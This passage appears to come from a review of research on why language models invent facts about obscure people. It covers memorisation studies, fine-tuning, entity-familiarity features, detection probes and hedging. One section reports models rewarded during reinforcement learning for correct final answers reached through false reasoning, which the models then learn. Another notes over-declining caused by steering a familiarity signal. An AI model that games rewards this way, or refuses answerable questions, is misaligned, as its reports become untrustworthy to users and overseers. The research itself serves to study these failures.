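Even the largest model, trained for longest on the smallest dataset (about 6.5 million facts), was wrong about roughly 5% of the facts it had seen. Greedy decoding reduced this to about 1.5%, but it also made the model give fewer of the correct answers when a question had several, such as the tracks on an album.

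Adding more facts made a model of a given size perform worse on the facts in its training data. Each extra fact was something else to memorise and did little to help with the others, whereas more text usually improves a language model. Training on a larger collection of obscure biographies might therefore let a model answer questions about more people, but less reliably. This effect is less certain with ordinary text, which repeats facts in different words.

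On facts missing from the training data, every model had an error rate of at least 50%, and long training eventually raised the error rate. The models had no option to decline, so the experiment measures how often they lacked the knowledge, not how willing they were to guess. Hron and colleagues estimated that reducing the error rate to 5% on facts in the training data would take a model about ten times larger than the size then considered the best use of computing power. They also trained programs to detect the errors, and larger models' errors were harder to detect.

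All these experiments used artificial data, small models or both. They give good evidence that repetition and size matter, but the exact thresholds probably don't apply to a commercial model trained on trillions of words.

### Teaching a model facts it doesn't know

An obvious way to supply a fact that a model lacks is to teach it during fine-tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), a study led by Zorik Gekhman, tested this with real facts and a version of Google's PaLM 2. The researchers first checked which questions the model could already answer, then fine-tuned it on sets that mixed known and unknown facts in different proportions.

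The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it also became more likely to answer other questions wrongly, including some it could previously have answered. Kalai and colleagues describe the pattern as an initial fall in hallucination followed by a rise, so stopping the training early should avoid much of the damage. The likely explanation is that each unknown example, besides teaching a fact, trained the model to give a definite answer that its existing knowledge didn't support.

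Katie Kang and colleagues found support for this explanation in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024). A model's answers to unfamiliar questions tended to resemble the answers attached to unfamiliar questions during fine-tuning. The model invented names and dates if those answers were specific names and dates, but tended to decline if the researchers changed them to "I don't know".

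So two models with the same gaps in their knowledge can respond to "Who was Edvin Munck?" very differently. This may be why guess rates differ so much between models of similar size. Both studies used models that are now old, but they tested ordinary facts on full language models, so their results are probably more relevant to chatbots than results from studies of invented biographies.

### Learning from invented facts

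Many current models also go through reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a question several times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Usually only the final answer determines success. A model could therefore write something false in its reasoning, reach the right answer anyway and receive a reward for the whole attempt.

Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested whether models learn these false statements. They trained six open models, the largest with about 30 billion parameters, on 3,609 questions from each of two sets. One set was TriviaQA, and the other asked about articles and stories the models had been trained on in an earlier stage. They used GPT-4.1 mini to find false statements in the reasoning of successful attempts by checking it against the source text or web pages.

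The researchers turned each false statement into a multiple-choice question with the falsehood and three other options. After the training step that had rewarded a falsehood, models chose it 4.83 percentage points more often on average. The rise was only 0.17 points for false statements from questions that weren't used in training, so the effect doesn't come from a general change in how the models answer such questions.

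A model learned false statements that it had retracted almost as strongly as those it hadn't. For example, it might write that Mount Everest is in Arizona, then correct itself and give the right answer. The effect was strongest for questions that the model seldom answered correctly. Questions about obscure people often fall into this group, so training on them could teach a model false facts about the people it knows least about. However, the study didn't sort its questions by rarity.

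The training also made models less likely to reject the falsehoods. When "None of the above" replaced one of the wrong options, the models chose it 7.23 percentage points less often after training with the reward than before. The learned falsehoods generally persisted through a second round of training. A standard penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point reduced the effect by only about half a point, from an average of 5.66 points on the set of articles and stories.

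Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge that a multiple-choice test doesn't show how often a model would repeat a falsehood in an ordinary answer. They also found that the models assigned a higher probability to the text of the rewarded falsehoods, which makes some effect on ordinary answers likely. A rise of about five points is small for any one statement, but 25–55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false fact, so training could reinforce a very large number of falsehoods.

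## Whether the fact is missing or out of reach

If a model gives the wrong birthplace for Edvin Munck, its weights may not contain the right one, or they may contain it but the question doesn't retrieve it. The model could have declined to answer in either case, so it may also have failed to detect whether its weights held any information about him.

| Situation | Test | Result that suggests it |
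|---|---|---|
| The fact was never stored | Show the model the text that comes just before the fact in its source | It still gets the fact wrong |
| The fact is stored but not recalled | Ask about the same fact without that text | It is right with the text and wrong without it |
| The model misjudges whether it knows the entity | Measure or change the internal signals that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones | The signals for a familiar name are active, but the model has no facts to give |

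Web search or a larger model can help when a fact is missing, and reasoning can help when the model has the fact but fails to recall it. A model that misjudges what it knows needs a better way to tell when to decline, search or express doubt.

### Questions with and without the source text

A team at Google applied the first two tests to 13 models in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. To test whether a model had "encoded" this fact, the researchers showed it the start of the article, up to the word before Paterson's name. In one version the model continued the text, and in the other it answered a question about the missing name. The model responded eight times in each version, and the fact counted as encoded if more than half of the gradable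 responses in either version were right.

To count as *knowing* the fact, a model has to answer four questions correctly without being shown the article. Two ask who the bassist is, in different words, and two reverse the direction and ask which band Paterson formed. The researchers test the model with and without reasoning, which they call thinking, and use the results to assign each fact to one of five profiles.

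| Profile | Right with the source text | Right on all four questions |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No, even with thinking |
| Recall failure | Yes | No, even with thinking |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking |

The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% without thinking and still failed on 11–12% with it. Smaller models more often lacked the fact. In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures rose to as much as 33% with thinking and 40% without.

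The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results for facts from the most and least viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Pages | Encoded | Encoded facts recalled directly | Encoded facts recalled with thinking | All facts recalled directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most viewed | 99.5% | 84.6% | about 96% | 84% |
| Least viewed | 94.5% | 63.3% | about 83% | 60% |

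Gemini's direct recall of rare facts was 60%. If it had encoded rare facts as often as popular ones, that figure would have risen only to about 63%. If it had instead recalled the rare facts it did encode as reliably as popular ones, the figure would have been about 80%. By these measures, most of its difficulty with little-viewed pages comes from failing to recall facts it has encoded.

Recall also depends on the direction of the question. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the article, and 74% when it reversed that order. If the article says that Munck designed a certain bridge, "What did Munck design?" follows the order and "Who designed the bridge?" reverses it. Thinking reduced the gap from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice versions, reversed questions were no harder than those in the original order, so the models could often recognise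 an answer they failed to produce.

Thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that reasoning models had failed to recall directly, but less than 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. This fits the finding by Gekhman and colleagues that reasoning, and even filler text, improves recall.

### How much "encoded" proves

The definition of knowing a fact is stricter than the definition of encoding it, which exaggerates the gap between encoding and recall. A model needs to pass only one of two tests to have encoded a fact, but all four to know it. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any one of these tests, and the article text makes no difference. If the results were independent, the model would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of facts and know only 0.9⁴ = 66%, so it would appear to have a large recall problem even though it had none.

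The same arithmetic can widen the gap between popular and rare facts. A 96% chance of passing each test gives an 85% chance of passing them all, while an 89% chance gives 63%. A seven-point difference per question therefore becomes a 22-point gap, about the size of Gemini's recall gap. The effect is smaller in practice because real results for the same fact aren't independent. Even if only the two direct questions count, some of the problem remains, since GPT-5 failed at least one of them for 17% of the facts it had encoded. The fairest comparison would use only a model's answers to the same question with and without the article text.

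The article text may also help a model work out an answer it hasn't stored. The researchers tried to prevent this by choosing facts that are hard to guess and testing encoding without letting the model think first. But the median passage has about 100 words, and a passage that names a band's city, period and other members narrows down the possible bassists.

The larger problem for rare names is the choice of facts. The researchers deliberately picked facts that models had probably encoded, which they describe as relatively prominent. Every fact comes from a Wikipedia article's opening summary of at least 50 words. Developers tend to favour Wikipedia as training text and other websites copy it, so models have probably seen even a little-viewed article several times. Munck has no article, so the 95–98% figure is very weak evidence of how often a model has stored facts about somebody like him.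 Better recall also can't supply a fact that the training text never contained, which is the case the singleton bound addresses.

Researchers could extend the test by showing a model the start of a local newspaper article or a museum's web page and checking whether the model completes the next fact. They would need open training data, such as OLMo's, to confirm that the model was trained on the page.

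### Losing an answer when the prompt changes

An earlier method does not need the source text. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked three models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, every trivia question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with some randomness. They treated a fact as missing if the right answer never appeared and as known if it appeared every time. They set aside questions with mixed results.

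The researchers then changed the prompt and asked the known questions again. The models now got 4–24% of them wrong. They made the most errors when the prompt began with three false answers to other questions, but they still got 4–12% wrong when the prompt told them to be factual and precise and gave one example. Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" when given that instruction.

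Adding another request for factual answers corrected 9–51% of the errors on known facts, but only about 1–3% of the errors on facts the model had seemed to lack. Rewording can therefore help, but almost only when the model has the answer. This particular wording is not a reliable fix, because a very similar instruction had caused some of the errors.

The two studies define a missing fact differently. If a model names Paterson only after reading the start of the article, the Google team counts the fact as encoded, but Simhi and colleagues would count it as missing if the name never appeared in six plain attempts. The six-attempt test probably overstates how many facts are missing, and the test with source text may overstate how many are stored. Simhi and colleagues also used common trivia questions, so their rates don't apply directly to rare names.

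Altering a model's neurons shows more directly that it can hold facts and lose access to them. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) searched seven models for neurons that each respond to one particular entity. When the researchers reversed the effect of such a neuron in Qwen2.5 7B, the model became much worse at recalling facts about that entity, but it still wrote fluently and recalled facts about other entities about as well as before. Activating the right neuron at a placeholder word could let the model recall the facts without seeing the name. The results were weaker in other model families. An obscure name might not strongly activate any such neuron, even if the model stores some facts about the entity, but the experiment didn't test this.

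### Features for known and unknown names

None of this explains why a model that can't produce Munck's birthplace will give another town instead of declining to answer. Some researchers have looked for an internal signal that marks whether a name is familiar to the model.

At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers in which many concepts overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite this list as a combination of a few patterns chosen from thousands. Researchers can then look for a pattern, called a feature, that is active in one kind of case and not in another.

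Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this method on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. Across all four types, they found one feature active almost only on known names and another active almost only on unknown ones. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-name feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and on the nonexistent film "20 Angry Men".

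They then changed the features while the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B answered questions:

- Strengthening the unknown-name feature made it decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and also a question about a well-known basketball player.
- Strengthening the known-name feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. Over all 100 questions, though, it declined only slightly less often.
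- Removing the unknown-name feature's direction from the weights made it decline much less often.

The team had found these features in the base model, so later training seems to have linked an existing signal to declining to answer. The unknown-name feature also made later parts of the model attend less to the name, including the parts that retrieve facts about it. A model that wrongly treats a name as unfamiliar might therefore decline too often and also fail to recall facts it has stored. The effects were similar but weaker in the two larger models.

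Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declines to answer by default unless features for known entities suppress the refusal. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates these features, so Claude answers. "Michael Batkin", an unknown name, doesn't activate them strongly enough, so Claude declines. When the researchers artificially activated these "known answer" features, Claude replied that Batkin plays chess. The intervention suppressed the refusal but supplied no facts about Batkin, so Claude produced a plausible sport.

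The same thing can happen without any intervention, because recognising a name takes less information than answering a question about it. Suppose a model has seen Munck's name in several lists of Danish engineers, but never with a birthplace. The name could look familiar enough to suppress the default refusal, and a large Danish city is then a likely continuation of "He was born in". Claude 3.5 Haiku made this kind of error when a user asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It named a famous deep-learning paper that he didn't write, and its features for known entities were weakly active. When the researchers suppressed those features enough, Claude declined to name a paper.

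This would explain why, as Fan and colleagues found, models tend to decline questions about invented items but struggle with obscure real ones. How often it happens is less certain, because Anthropic examined a few prompts in detail and its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

### Follow-up studies in 2026

Changing a feature can control a model's behaviour even if the model doesn't normally rely on that feature. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, note that Ferrando and colleagues' interventions were about twice the size of the model's whole internal state at that point. When Che and Li repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B, they also got many more refusals. But when they kept the unknown-name feature within the range it takes on ordinary questions, the refusal rate barely changed.

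Their main test copies the feature's value from a question about an unknown name into a matching question about a known one. They then calculate

strength = change in the refusal rate after copying ÷ normal difference in refusal rates.

For example, suppose a model declines 70% of questions about unknown names and 10% of questions about known ones, a difference of 60 points. If copying the feature's value raises the rate for known names to 13%, it reproduces 3 of those 60 points, so the strength is 5%. A strength of 100% would mean that the feature alone could account for the whole difference. Che and Li found that copying reproduced only a small fraction of the difference for both published features.

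For entities with a common name and a rare alias, models answered less accurately when the question used the alias. Giving the alias the common name's value on the known-name feature did not restore the lost accuracy, so making a name register as familiar is evidently not enough for the model to recall facts about it.

So the features are real signs of familiarity, but they are probably only a small part of what makes a model decline to answer. Other parts of the model may carry the same information. It is still plausible that models refuse by default and that familiar names suppress the refusal, though single features are weak evidence for this.

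*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested newer and somewhat larger models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,200 real Polish people and places across ten levels of popularity and 240 invented ones. A simple classifier, or probe, read each model's internal state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, and could separate real names from invented ones in all four model families. In the two families trained heavily on Polish, the probe's score also rose with the name's popularity (average correlations of 0.28 to 0.57). In Gemma 4 and Qwen3, the correlation was at most 0.11, even at 14 billion parameters. Familiarity with obscure Polish names seems to depend more on a model's training data than on its size.

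Only Gemma 4 12B ever declined to answer. When Brzezinka pushed its internal state towards unfamiliarity, its refusal rate for well-known names rose from 24% to 100%. Pushing it towards familiarity reduced the rate for unknown names from 73% to zero. This repeats the earlier result in a newer model, but the objection about strong interventions also applies.

Qwen3 14B may be more informative because nobody had to change it. Its internal state carried a usable signal that distinguished invented names from real ones, yet it never declined to answer, and it was right only 16% of the time about even the most popular tenth of the real names. The word "misjudges" is therefore slightly misleading for some wrong answers, since the model may detect that a name is unfamiliar and guess anyway.

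*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found one feature that was active in every refusal, but also in 49% of the wrong answers. A search through all 32,768 of the autoencoder's features found nothing comparable for wrong answers, only features for their topic, phrasing and format. Wrong answers may have no common internal cause, but the autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the model's state, so it could have missed one.

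These replications all used fairly small models, so it is unclear how well their results apply to the leading ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a commercial model, but it is now old.

### Detecting invented details as a model writes

A probe can also run while a model writes a long answer. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes on five models, the largest being Llama 3.3 70B. They had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web for the names, dates and citations in the models' answers and label each as supported or not. For each token, the probe then calculates

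p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the model's internal state, w and b are numbers learned from the labels, and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The highest value within a name or date is its score.

Performance is measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen unsupported detail gets a higher score than a randomly chosen supported one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation 1. For long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, the best probe reached 0.90, while a method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary reached 0.71.

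The probe caught 72% of the unsupported details at a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of the supported ones. Suppose a biography contains 100 names and dates, 20 of them invented. The probe would flag about 14 of the invented details and 8 of the correct ones, so more than a third of its flags would be false. The flags could still help someone decide what to check first.

The labels contain errors, so the true performance is uncertain. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 labels. In a test with planted errors, Claude found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details. The biography prompts asked about famous people, so the results may not hold for people like Munck. The method is also less suited to detecting false combinations of real things. "Munck was born in Oslo" contains no invented name, so such a detector could easily miss entity confusion.

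Probes trained on one model worked nearly as well on text written by another, with AUCs usually within 0.04. They must therefore detect something more general than a signal that the model itself is guessing, perhaps whether a detail fits what the model reading the text has learned. Probes on larger models did better, which supports this explanation.

Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to make Llama 3.3 70B stop and decline to answer whenever the probe's score was too high. On SimpleQA, the model normally attempted about 80% of the questions and got less than 30% of those right. The probe made the remaining answers more reliable, but reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers. The researchers consider this impractical for ordinary use.

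### Expressing doubt instead of declining

Yona and colleagues argue that such losses are hard to avoid because calibration isn't enough. Like a forecaster who predicts the annual average chance of rain every day, a model can be calibrated and still give no sign of which answers are wrong. Separating right answers from wrong ones takes discrimination, which AUC measures. They report that published methods usually reach AUCs of 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. Their simulated model, which lost about half of its correct answers when it cut its errors to 5%, had an AUC of 0.71. At 0.85 it would lose about 28% of them, and the loss would fall below 5% only at 0.95 or above.

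The claim that 0.95 is far above anything reported for such tasks is too strong, because the best probe on Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.98 on TriviaQA. But those are common trivia questions, and the probe had been trained on others from the same set. On SimpleQA, the loss of correct answers was about as large as the simulation predicts.

They propose that a model should answer and express as much doubt as its internal uncertainty warrants, which they call faithful uncertainty. Internal uncertainty is how likely the model is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. Suppose it would name Aarhus as Munck's birthplace in six of ten attempts and other towns in the rest. The faithful answer would be "Probably Aarhus, but I'm not sure" rather than a plain "Aarhus". If 60 of 100 such answers were right, declining to answer would avoid 40 errors but lose 60 correct answers. Hedging would keep the correct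 answers and warn the user that any of the 100 could be wrong. The same signal could trigger a search in a model with web access.

This seems more achievable than perfect discrimination, because the model only has to report how consistent its answers are, not whether they are right. Training is still difficult because a fixed set of examples can teach a model to express doubt about facts it has learned, or to hedge whenever a name looks rare, regardless of its internal state. Yona and colleagues respond to the objection that users prefer confident answers by arguing that a model can limit its doubt to a single date or name.

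But a consistent answer can still be false. GPT-4o listed the same five invented Hackergame challenges each time it was asked, so a faithful version would have presented them with confidence. Yona and colleagues call such cases honest mistakes and accept that only more knowledge can fix them. Such repeated errors may be especially common for rare names, where a model has little other information to use.

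Hedging also suits some errors better than others. If a model says it is unsure of a birthplace, a reader can check it, for example in the parish records in Aarhus. But if ChatGPT had written that Arve Hjalmar Holmen had *possibly* murdered two of his sons, the answer could have harmed him almost as much as stating it outright, so a model should decline to make accusations against private people.
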